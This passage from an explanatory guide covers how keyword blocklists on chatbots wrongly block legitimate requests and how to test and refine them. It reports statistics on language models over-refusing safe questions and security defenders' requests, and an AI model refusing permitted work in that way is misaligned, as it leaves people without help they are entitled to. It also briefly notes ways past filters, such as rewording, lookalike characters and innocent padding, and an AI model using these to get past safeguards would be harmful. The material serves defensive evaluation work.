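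School monitoring software has the same problem with web pages. *GoGuardian*, a review by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined a product of that name that flags the pages students open if they contain certain keywords. Most of the flagged sites were unobjectionable, including health articles, job listings and college recruitment pages. The company acknowledges in its user guides that a keyword may be deep in a page's source code, where a student would not see it, much less have searched for it. The reviewers repeated their test a few months later, after the company said it had adjusted its keywords, and found little improvement.

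String matching can also fail because of text in a programmer's files or notes. In 2026, pickles.news' *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* described a repeatable test of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and editing code. A user creates an empty project, saves one small file in it with the note "add HERMES.md", and asks Claude Code to say hello. The result was an error message that the user had run out of extra usage. The post attributes at least three such failures to string matching on customers' own files and notes. This is one developer's account, and the matching seems to have concerned billing, not misuse. Still, rewording the request would not have helped, because the string was in the note.

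### Copilot's hidden list and ChatGPT's six names

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came with a blocklist of 1,170 words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, discovered it in 2021. Copilot stored each word as a hash, a value computed from its letters, so the program could check for matches but users couldn't read the list. According to NYU Tandon's *Banned*, the list applied both to what the programmer typed and to what Copilot suggested. It included offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked intended more to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone from offensive text.

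Users discovered other entries when Copilot stopped responding to code that contained "gender" or "sex", and they complained in the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*. One contributor called this a bug because GitHub had not documented it. Another, who worked in the fashion industry, wrote that age and gender were integral to the data there and had nothing to do with politics. None of the replies reports a fix.

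If a programmer renames a database field called "gender", other programs that read the same data under the old name will break unless they are changed too. As with the product feature names in the support bot's traffic, somebody else chose the field name, and the person asking the question has to use it.

A personal name is even harder to replace. In late 2024, people noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped with an error when certain names came up. Willison (2024), a programmer's note, lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of the six had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. In 2023, the model made up lurid claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court.

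An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output that acted on these names in any context. OpenAI presumably wanted to stop false statements about the six. But blocking a name also blocks true statements about that person and statements about other people who share the name. Turley and Zittrain are law professors, and a student may have to write about either of them.

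The error also ended the conversation. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that users had to open a new chat to continue, so anyone in a long exchange lost it. Changing the spelling got past the filter, as expected with exact matching. IFLScience's *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name David Mayer* confirmed that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer", but this does little to help someone who needs a text about a person named Mayer.

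OpenAI's filter covered only the ChatGPT apps. According to Willison, it did not affect developers who used the models through the company's programming interface. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" but kept the other names blocked for the time being. In the forum discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, contributors suspected that the names were blocked because of requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, which lets people have their personal data erased, or as a last resort after someone threatened to sue. If legal threats were the reason, the blocks made legal sense for OpenAI, even though nearly everyone they stopped was asking a legitimate question.

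### What a hit says about the request

How often this happens depends on the traffic, and wrong blocks can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one of the ten words occurs in 20% of the support bot's 9,980 legitimate daily requests and in 12 of its 20 daily misuse requests. The filter then makes 1,996 wrong blocks a day and 12 correct ones. Its recall of 60% sounds tolerable, but its precision is only 0.6% (12 ÷ 2,008).

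Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where that number comes from. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of misuse after a hit = odds of misuse before × (hit rate among misuse ÷ hit rate among legitimate requests)

Before filtering, the odds that a message is misuse are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The filter flags 60% of misuse and 20% of legitimate messages, so a hit triples the odds to 3 to 499. The probability that a flagged message is misuse is therefore 3 out of 502, again about 0.6%.

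The ratio measures how strongly a hit indicates misuse. A ratio of 3 means that a listed word triples the odds of misuse, but when those odds start at 1 to 499, a request containing a listed word is still far more likely to be legitimate. The next table changes one hit rate at a time and keeps the traffic at 10,000 requests with 20 cases of misuse.

| Situation | Legitimate requests with a hit | Misuse requests with a hit | Ratio | Precision |
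|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support bot | 20% (1,996) | 12 of 20 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Bot with less technical customers | 5% (499) | 12 of 20 | 12 | 2.3% |
| A shop's bot | 1% (about 100) | 12 of 20 | 60 | 10.7% |
| Support bot, misusers reword | 20% (1,996) | 2 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

The same ten-word list has nearly twenty times the precision at a shop whose customers mostly ask about parcels, so an operator who copies a list that worked well elsewhere may get very different results. Even at the shop, the list wrongly blocks about eight people for each misuse request it stops.

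Catching more misuse wouldn't make the support bot's blocklist much more precise. If the list caught all 20 cases and the legitimate hit rate stayed at 20%, the ratio would be 5 and the precision 1%. Only a much lower legitimate hit rate could raise precision enough. For half of all blocks to be correct at a recall of 60%, that rate would have to fall to 0.12%, or 12 legitimate requests a day, which won't happen because a security company's customers will keep writing about passwords.

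The last row of the table assumes that most misusers have learned to reword, so that only 2 of their 20 requests contain a listed word. A hit rate of 10% is plausible, given that the shorter list of Liu and colleagues caught at most 17% of captions after one synonym substitution. The ratio is now 0.5, which means that a hit halves the odds of misuse, because legitimate customers still use the listed words and most misusers avoid them. About 1 in 1,000 blocked messages is misuse, compared with 18 of the 8,002 that pass, or about 1 in 445. An operator looking for misuse would therefore do better to read a random sample of the messages that passed than a sample of the blocked ones.

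These rates are averages, and blocking can affect some groups of users far more than others. Suppose system administrators send a quarter of all legitimate requests, and 60% of theirs contain a listed word. If the filter blocks 20% of legitimate requests overall, it blocks less than 7% of everyone else's. Administrators would find the bot close to useless, but an operator who tested it with a few beginner's questions would hardly notice the filter.

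### Web filters and health sites

The best measurements of this trade-off come from tests of an older kind of filter. In 2002, the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health policy organisation, tested whether pornography filters also blocked health information. *Filters to weed out Internet pornography can also block health info* (2003), a note in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reports that the researchers tested the six most commonly used products. Each had settings from lenient to strict.

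Making the filters stricter had very little effect on how much pornography they blocked. According to PBS (2002), they blocked 87% of pornographic sites at the least restrictive setting and 91% at the most restrictive. Libraries and schools that used the strict settings would also have blocked 24% of health information.

Some topics fared much worse than that average. CBS News reported the share of sites on each topic that the filters blocked at the most restrictive setting. Dividing 91% by each share gives the same ratio as in the support bot's table.

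| Topic | Sites blocked at the strictest setting | Ratio to pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Condoms | 55% | 1.7 |
| Safe sex | 50% | 1.8 |
| Birth control | 35% | 2.6 |
| Pregnancy | 32% | 2.8 |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 23% | 4.0 |

At the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about one in ten harmless results for "condoms" and "safe sex", and the share of pornography they blocked was nearly 9 times as high. Stricter settings reduced that ratio to less than 2 on topics where a teenager might most need an answer. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), the foundation's own summary, concludes that filters can block pornography without much harm to health research if nobody sets them too strictly. That seems fair for health information as a whole, but a school nurse looking for material on condoms would have lost about a tenth of it even at the least restrictive setting.

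The study tested commercial products, so it doesn't show how much of the blocking came from matching words and how much from other methods. The products are also long out of date, but the pattern has persisted. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) found that American school districts, virtually all of which buy filters that sort websites into categories, were blocking sex education and suicide prevention for gay and transgender teenagers. Some districts also blocked pages that the software had classed as "education" or "news". Blocking a category, much like blocking a word, blocks a whole subject, even for people with a good reason to read about it.

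Paul Resnick, a co-author of the Kaiser study, wanted a "public and open process" for choosing the settings. Few chatbot operators will hold public hearings. But the person who picks the words seldom works in the field that uses them, so asking a few administrators or nurses would reveal the worst entries before anyone has to complain.

### What the blocks cost

The blocklist stops the support bot from answering 1,996 legitimate questions a day. If one in ten of those customers telephones instead and each call takes ten minutes, staff spend about 33 hours a day on the calls, or close to three hours for each of the 12 misuse requests the list stops. Some of the blocked questions are also urgent. A customer who has just found her files encrypted will almost certainly write "ransomware" in her first message, so the bot refuses to answer when she most needs help.

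A block can also waste other people's time. In The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025), Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old Californian, describes a Spanish lesson on newscasts. The school's web filter blocked every link the teacher had picked from the broadcaster Telemundo, so he had to fill the 90-minute class with something else. The article also reports a nationally representative survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, in which about 70% of both teachers and students said web filters got in the way of assignments.

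People who often run into a filter learn to write around it. When Copilot stopped responding to "gender", one reply in the GitHub discussion suggested putting "x_" in front of the word or making up codewords. The advice is sensible, but following it means that honest programmers disguise ordinary words as if they had something to hide. Disguising words was risky at Midjourney, where an error message warned users that they could lose access for circumventing the filter to break the rules. Rockwell's British spelling was correct English, but she had clearly used it to get past a ban.

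This also makes the operator's records misleading. Once a customer has learned to write "login", the list no longer wrongly blocks their requests, so the count of wrong blocks falls even though the list has not improved.

Others avoid the filtered network. Siddique does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's network, whenever she can. Three-quarters of the teachers in the survey said that students used workarounds to reach an unfiltered internet. Some of those students surely wanted games rather than wrongly blocked sites like Telemundo, so the figure doesn't measure how many left because of wrong blocks. It does suggest that leaving is easy, and a chatbot is at least as easy to replace as a school network.

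A customer of the security company who can't get her log past the filter can paste it into any public chatbot. The log may contain the names of her firm's computers and the weak points the software found on them. The support bot's operator would then have no record of the question and couldn't correct a bad answer. For a list that is supposed to prevent leaks, this outcome is worse than having no list, because an employee who gets tired of the company's filtered assistant and switches to a private account enters the project's codename where the employer has no filter.

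## Testing the filter for misses and wrong blocks

To test a blocklist, an operator has to send it requests for which the right result is already known. The support bot's operator needs two sets of these. The *must-block set* contains requests the filter should stop, and any that get through are misses. The *must-pass set* contains legitimate requests, and any the filter stops are wrong blocks. Building these sets is most of the work, because a careless choice of requests can make almost any filter look good.

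### Writing down what the filter should stop

The operator begins with a written rule. "Block hacking questions" is too vague for a security company, since many of its customers ask about hacking. A usable rule describes what the answer would let somebody do, such as get into someone else's account.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five criteria for judging such a request: its contribution to an attack, the risk of that attack, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users can be expected to make it. The criteria apply to the technical content of the request and not to the user's stated reason, which is sensible because anyone can claim to be an administrator. The support bot's operator can estimate the last criterion by counting old support tickets.

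Some requests are hard to classify as legitimate or harmful. A customer may ask for a mock phishing e-mail to train her staff, and a fraudster could use the same text. The operator should decide before the test whether the filter should block such requests. Otherwise the testers will be tempted to accept whatever the filter does.

### Several wordings of each misuse request

Suppose the operator collects 40 misuse requests and has each one written in five ways, for 200 messages. The first version uses the obvious technical term, the second uses a synonym, the third describes the thing without naming it, the fourth contains a spelling mistake, and the fifth is in another language that customers use. The writers should not see the blocklist, because people who know its words will tend to use or avoid them.

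If the list stops 110 of the 200 messages, its recall is 55%, which measures how well it stops casual users. The number of requests it stops in all five wordings is also worth reporting, because it measures how well the list stops persistent users. If that number is only 3 of the 40, someone willing to try all five wordings would get an answer to the other 37 requests.

The operator should also set aside half of the 40 requests, with all their wordings, and not look at their results until the list is finished. Whoever repairs the list will add the wordings it missed, so a second run on the same messages would show nearly perfect recall even if the list still missed most new wordings.

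### Legitimate requests from real tickets

The must-pass set should be a random sample of real support tickets. Invented test questions are usually short and tidy, while real customers paste in logs and quote alerts. The tickets should date from before the filter went live, because customers have since learned to write "login" to avoid being blocked. Staff should remove names and access keys but leave the rest of the wording unchanged.

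Somebody has to read all the tickets first, because any misuse requests among them belong in the other set. If one request in every 500 is misuse, a random sample of 300 has nearly an even chance of containing at least one. The reader can also note each sender's job. If few of the senders are system administrators, the operator can draw extra tickets from that group and report their results separately.

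Some words deserve extra test sentences, and *InjecGuard* (2024) describes a way to find them. It covers guard models trained to screen requests for prompt injection. The researchers ranked words by how common they were in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests. Words that ranked much higher among the attacks became candidates. After removing unsuitable ones, the researchers had a language model write harmless sentences containing the rest: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

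This test, called NotInject, is still in use. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one guard model wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. A blocklist blocks any message that contains a listed word. A second listed word matters only if the operator deletes the first from the list, because the message will stay blocked.

### Pairs that share a listed word

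The misuse and legitimate requests in the two sets so far may differ in vocabulary as well as purpose. To separate vocabulary from purpose, the operator adds pairs of requests that share a listed word but differ in purpose, such as "How do I find a keylogger on my laptop?" and "How do I hide a keylogger on my wife's laptop?"

The best-known example of such pairs is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which tests language models for over-refusal, meaning a model's own refusal of a legitimate request. It contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, 25 in each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions, and questions about video games or sport. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

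Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words that makes a trained model behave rather like a keyword blocklist.

The unsafe questions exposed the opposite fault. On the safe questions alone, one version of a model from the French company Mistral would have ranked first of the five set-ups tested, because it fully or partly refused only 4 of the 250. But it fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones.

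An exact-match list blocks both requests in such a pair because both contain the listed word, so it is always right about exactly half of the requests. The pairs are more useful for testing a filter that is supposed to take context into account. The two requests should differ in what the answer would help somebody do. Adding "I need this for my job" to the harmless version is not enough, because a person with bad intentions can add it too.

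The 2023 results no longer describe current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six current models on prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. The paper describes the classic over-refusal tests as "close to saturated", meaning the models now refuse very few of their prompts. An operator who used only these tests might conclude that over-refusal had almost disappeared.

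Several other collections have followed XSTest:

- *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. It includes a hard subset of 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and a separate set of toxic prompts.
- Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended the paired design to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marked the words likely to cause a refusal. They also wrote 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, to test whether a model takes account of the situation it has been given.
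- Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, cover a single trade, biological research. Each of their 47 sets contains three prompts with the same task and a different protein, ranging from harmless to potentially dangerous. Refusal rates across 19 models ran from under 1% to about 95%.

All of these are tests of language models, and none contains the support bot's product names or alerts. The operator can copy their design but has to write its own questions.

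### Running the test and reading every error

Test messages should go through the chat window's own software, as a customer's would, so that the test includes normalisation and any splitting of the text. A good start is ten short messages that each contain one listed word. If any of them gets through, the filter is not working as configured, perhaps because it failed to load its rules, and the rest of the run would be meaningless.

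A blocklist always gives the same result for the same message, so one run per message is enough. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, which is why Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times.

For each message, the operator records whether the filter or the model stopped it. Jordan likewise counts blocks by a provider's classifier separately from the model's own refusals. A harmful request that the filter misses but the model refuses still counts as a filter failure, though it causes no harm. When the model refuses a legitimate question that the filter passed, changing the word list won't help the customer.

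Sorting the model's replies with another word list can miscount refusals. Röttger and colleagues tried counting every reply that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster was counted as one because it began with condolences. This method counted refusals to 13.2% of the safe questions for GPT-4, while people reading the replies counted 8.4%, including partial refusals. Two people labelled every reply and agreed in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the model.

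Next, somebody reads every error, because the operator can't choose a fix from the total alone. For a wrong block, the reader notes every entry that matched, the customer's job, and whether the word was in the question or in a pasted log. For a miss, the reader notes whether the message got past the list by using another form of a listed word, a synonym, a foreign language, or a plain description.

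A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate for one type of question. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 safe questions (6.4%), but 13 of those refusals were among the 25 questions about the private details of fictional characters. The support bot's errors could be similarly concentrated among administrators' questions.

### What a small test can show

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested a keyword filter with nine patterns. The filter cut successful attacks from 10 to 7 out of 20 on one model and from 9 to 5 out of 20 on another, and it blocked none of 10 harmless prompts. Niloy and Rahaman call this result provisional, and ten prompts are too few to rule out a high rate of wrong blocks.

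If a filter wrongly blocks a share *r* of legitimate requests, the chance that *n* random ones all get through is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The larger *r* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5% is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 10, this is 26%. A filter that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate requests would still pass a test of ten prompts about one time in eighteen.

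| Legitimate requests tested, none blocked | Highest plausible rate of wrong blocks | Wrong blocks a day at the support bot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same bound for all but the smallest tests. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many requests. For most operators 300 is a reasonable size, since two people can read that many in a day or so.

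The formula assumes that the requests are independent. Weidener and colleagues sent 19 models 15 prompts that any well-adjusted model should refuse, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the researchers give a 95% interval for the refusal rate that starts at 95.1%. But repeating a prompt reveals little about how a model would respond to other prompts. If each prompt counted only once, a perfect score would give an interval that starts at about 80%. The support bot's must-block set has the same weakness, because its 200 messages express only 40 requests.

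### China's two question banks

Official tests have the same limits. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology*, applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It describes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

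These figures come from an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Both texts also describe a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week, but the status of the provisions changed between the two.

| Provision | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
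|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | recommended | reference appendix |
| At least 95% refusals on questions to refuse | required | reference appendix |
| At most 5% refusals on questions to answer | required | reference appendix |
| Check user input with keywords, classification models and other means | required | main text, required |
| Refuse obviously extreme questions and those that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others | required | main text, required |

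In the 2024 document, a provider that ignored a recommendation could still receive a full pass. The 2025 standard puts all the figures in the table in an appendix headed "for Reference". Its main text therefore requires a provider to check what users write but does not set the length of its word list. The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. The figures still carry some weight, because the standard supports the registration of AI services and gives the authorities a reference for judging them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

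A model that refuses 15 of the 300 questions it should answer has a measured rate of 5%, which just passes the 5% limit. The 95% interval for 15 in 300 runs from about 3% to 8%, so the true rate could be well over the limit. A model with a true rate of 6% would pass more than one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 5%, a model would have to refuse no more than 8 of the 300.

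A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct a poor choice of subjects. The bank of questions that a service should answer must cover at least China's political system, culture, history and geography, along with gender, age, occupation, health and a few other subjects, but not computer security. If 15 of the 300 sampled questions happened to concern computer security, a service that refused only those 15 would pass with a 5% refusal rate, even though security specialists would get no answers from it.

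Evidence from that trade suggests how large the gap can be. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of 2,390 real requests from cyber defenders, and 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". For specialised models, the standard lets a provider leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions the model should answer, as long as they appear in the bank it should refuse. The standard does not call for extra questions from the specialists' own field.

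### Detect-only mode on live traffic

Old tickets don't show how customers write this month, so the operator also runs the list in detect-only mode, which records hits but lets every message through. Customers never see a block, so they have no reason to change their wording. But misuse that the list would have stopped also reaches the model. On the figures assumed for the bot, that is about a dozen requests a day, though the model may refuse some of them.

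Staff can read the hit rate from the log and estimate precision by checking a random sample of the hits. If they check 300 and find no misuse, precision is at most about 1%, by the same formula used for wrong blocks.

Misses are much harder to find this way. On the assumed figures, the list lets through nearly 8,000 messages a day, 8 of which are misuse requests. A random sample of 300 of those messages has about a 26% chance of containing a misuse request, so finding none reveals very little about recall. The operator has to measure recall with the must-block set and use live traffic mainly to count wrong blocks. Staff can add any misuse request they find to the must-block set, along with four rewordings of it.

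The trial should last at least a week, because administrators and home users may write on different days. A new product or a widely reported attack can also change the result, even if the list stays the same. After news of a ransomware outbreak, far more customers will write "ransomware" to ask whether they are protected, so an operator who tested the list a month earlier would have underestimated how many customers it blocks.

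## Widening the match with word forms, synonyms, exceptions and similarity

The operator can see from the testers' notes how each message got past the list or triggered it, and most kinds of error have a standard repair. Some repairs make the list match more text and others less. Nearly all reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the operator has to estimate both effects before making a change.

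For comparison, the unrepaired list wrongly blocks 1,996 requests a day and correctly catches 12 on the figures assumed for the support bot, or about 166 wrong blocks per catch.

### Character variants and word stems

Basic normalisation converts capitals to lowercase. A user can still write "password" with a Cyrillic а, which looks like the Latin letter but has a different code, or with digits, as in "p4ssw0rd". Unicode, the character encoding standard, defines a normal form that converts some variants, such as the extra-wide letters in Japanese text, but does not change the Cyrillic а. The filter therefore needs its own table of lookalikes. Customers seldom type such characters, so converting them adds few wrong blocks.

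Deleting punctuation is riskier. It catches "pass-word" and "s.h.e.l.l", but it also turns "she'll" into "shell", so the bot would block "She'll need a new licence key."

A *stemmer* is a program that cuts the endings off words so that different forms match each other. If both the list and the message go through it, the entry "exploit" also matches "exploits", "exploited" and "exploitation". The list then catches plurals without new entries. But the entry "phishing" becomes "phish", which also matches "I think I've been phished", a sentence a victim might write. The entry "inject" also matches "injection", as it would with substring matching.

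Stemmers also merge words with different meanings. The Porter stemmer, long a standard one for English, reduces "operating", "operation" and "operative" to "oper", so a list that included "operative" would block every question about an operating system. Because the list has only ten entries, the operator can avoid this by adding the wanted forms by hand, for example adding "passwords" but not "injection".

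### Misspellings and edit distance

To catch misspellings such as "pasword", the filter can measure the *edit distance* between each word in a message and each blocklist entry. This is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. The operator sets a maximum distance, and any word within it counts as a match.

| Entry | Word in the message | Edits | Distance |
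|---|---|---|---|
| password | pasword | delete an s | 1 |
| password | passwort | d to t | 1 |
| shell | shall | e to a | 1 |
| inject | infect | j to f | 1 |
| password | passport | w to p, d to t | 2 |
| exploit | explain | o to a, t to n | 2 |
| shell | hello | delete the s, add an o | 2 |

A tolerance of one edit catches the typing error and, by luck, the German word. It also makes "shell" match "shall", although both words are harmless in nearly every message the bot receives. With a tolerance of two, the filter would block "Hello, can you explain this alert?" on two counts. It would still miss "passcode", which is three edits from "password", and no sensible tolerance would catch "login".

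Short words cause most of the collisions because more words are spelled like them. If the operator allows one edit only for entries of seven letters or more, "shell" and "inject" need an exact match again, and the other eight entries resemble hardly any English words except their own plurals. The basic method counts swapping two letters, as in "passwrod", as two edits. A common variant counts it as one, so it suits typing errors better.

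Matching misspellings adds wrong blocks even when no misspelling collides with another word. Honest customers presumably mistype as often as anyone else, so each extra catch brings about as many wrong blocks as each catch the list already makes.

### Adding synonyms

Suppose the operator adds synonyms for all ten entries, including "login" and "passcode". The list now catches 16 of the 20 misuse requests instead of 12, which raises recall from 60% to 80%. The share of legitimate requests with a hit also rises, from 20% to 30%, so wrong blocks increase from 1,996 to 2,994 a day. That is 998 more wrong blocks for four more catches, or about 250 per catch, compared with 166 for each of the original twelve. Operators usually list the most distinctive words first, so the synonyms that remain are more ordinary.

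Taking synonyms from a thesaurus makes this worse. *Automatic thesaurus generation*, a page from a textbook on search engines, gives the example of a program that expands a search for "interest rate" to "interest rate fascinate evaluate". The same method applied to "inject" could add "insert", and the bot would block a customer who asked where to insert her licence key. The textbook says that expansion can reduce precision significantly, particularly for ambiguous words, and that specialist fields generally need their own thesaurus.

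A better way to choose entries is to count how often each candidate occurs in harmful and in harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this to remove dangerous biology from a language model's training documents. They had another model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky topics and check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They then kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the risky papers.

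The resulting list caught 98% of the risky documents in their test, with a precision of 58%. Given the size of the test set, this implies that it also flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which were ordinary biology papers. Precision fell to 44% when they added web pages to the test, but a drop was inevitable because they had taken those pages from ones the list had already flagged. Even with terms chosen by frequency, the list was poor at distinguishing risky biology papers from harmless ones, and the support bot's list has a similar problem with security questions.

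A blocklist designed to catch every target document tends to include common words. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for removing stories and essays about hostile AI from training data. Its designers wanted it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the data. Ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominated the hits.

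### Exceptions for safe phrases

Exceptions narrow the match. The operator lists phrases that customers use innocently, such as "reset my password" or the product name "Ransomware Guard", and the filter ignores blocked words inside them.

If a safe phrase lets the whole message through, anyone can add "Ransomware Guard" to a request for working ransomware and get past the list. A safer rule removes the safe phrase and checks what remains. "How do I switch on Ransomware Guard?" then passes, while "How do I write ransomware that Ransomware Guard won't catch?" still matches because the first "ransomware" remains.

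Product names and the exact text of alerts make the best exceptions. The company wrote them, so it can list them all, and they help customers who can't reword their questions. Everyday phrases are harder to cover because honest customers can word a question in as many ways as anyone else. An operator who lists "reset my password" will soon get a request that says "change my old password". An exception can also let a harmful request through, since someone trying to take over a colleague's account can write "my password" too.

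### Requiring two listed words

Another way to narrow the match is to block a message only if it contains two different listed words. The customer who asked about Shelley's account used one, "password", so her question would pass. But "How do I hide a keylogger on my wife's laptop?" contains only one listed word and would pass too. The rule does little for customers who paste in logs, because several hundred lines may well contain both "payload" and "exploit".

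O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of two blocklist terms on their training documents, and about 8% of the main collection still reached it. Most chat messages are much shorter than these documents, so the same threshold would be harder to reach in a chatbot, and the filter would miss more requests that it should block.

The operator can instead match any request that contains a word from each of two lists, one of actions such as "write", "hide" and "steal", and one of objects such as "ransomware", "keylogger" and "password". This rule matches the request about the wife's laptop again. It also matches "Where does the program hide the keylogger it removed?", although the customer only wants to know where the quarantine folder is.

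The next table puts assumed figures on these changes, each applied separately to the original list.

| List | Misuse caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Wrong blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten words | 12 of 20 | 1,996 | 166 |
| With synonyms | 16 of 20 | 2,994 | 187 |
| With exceptions | 11 of 20 | 1,497 | 136 |
| Two listed words required | 5 of 20 | 499 | 100 |

On these figures, exceptions offer the best trade-off, because they prevent 499 honest customers a day from being blocked and miss one more misuse request. Requiring two words prevents more of these wrongful blocks but catches less than half as many misuse requests. All four versions still block at least a hundred honest customers for each misuse request they stop.

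### Graham's spam filter and the weighing of words

All of these rules treat a listed word as either present or absent. A filter can instead give every word a weight and judge by the total, so innocent words count in the message's favour. E-mail filters began doing this more than twenty years ago.

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. The first rules worked well. The word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his other mail. The ratio of those two rates is about 66, compared with 3 for the support bot's whole list. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and as he made the rules stricter, they stopped more legitimate mail.

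He then let the computer find the evidence, using about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the program calculated

weight = (*b* ÷ *B*) ÷ (*b* ÷ *B* + 2*g* ÷ *G*)

where *b* and *g* are the word's occurrences in spam and in legitimate mail, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of messages in each collection. A word that occurs 30 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail gets 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.75. Graham doubled the legitimate count to reduce false positives. He also kept every weight between 0.01 and 0.99, so no single word could settle the matter.

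To score a new message, the program took the fifteen words with weights furthest from 0.5. It multiplied their weights together to get one number, then subtracted each weight from 1 and multiplied the results together to get a second. The score was the first number divided by the sum of the two, and the program treated any message that scored above 0.9 as spam.

Weighting words this way can separate two requests that an exact-match list can't. In an invented example, "keylogger" weighs 0.8, "find" 0.1 and "hide" 0.9, and other words are ignored. A request to find a keylogger scores 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, and passes. A request to hide one scores 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.02), or 0.97, and is blocked.

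Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives. He filtered his own mail using word weights calculated from that mail, and recommended that everyone do the same. The filter found signs of spam that would never have occurred to him, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic term. His earlier software had a list of words, including the programming language Lisp, that let any message containing them through. The new filter identified these words automatically, along with others he hadn't thought of. It also treated a disguised obscenity as stronger evidence of spam than the plain one, since hardly anyone writes the disguised form innocently.

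In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham called Bayesian text classification an old and established field and did not claim to have invented it. He said the surprise was how well such a simple version worked.

The support bot is a harder case than Graham's inbox. Its operator sees about 20 misuse requests a day and would need 200 days to collect 4,000, even if staff could find every one. Graham's formula also treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely before it counts any words. A score of 0.97 corresponds to odds of 36 to 1, but the odds that any given request to the bot is misuse are only 1 to 499. Multiplying the two gives odds of 36 to 499, so a request with that score has only about a 7% chance of being misuse.

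Counting innocent words in a message's favour also creates a new way past the filter. One spam message reached Graham because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other words from his work as a programmer. Someone could deliberately get a harmful request through to the bot by pasting a harmless log under it.

### Filtering by similarity to known questions

Each weight still belongs to a particular word, so the filter has no weight for "passcode" until the word appears in its training examples. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that a trained model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embedding of "I forgot my passcode" should be close to that of "I forgot my password" even if the operator has never seen the first sentence.

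Programs usually compare two embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

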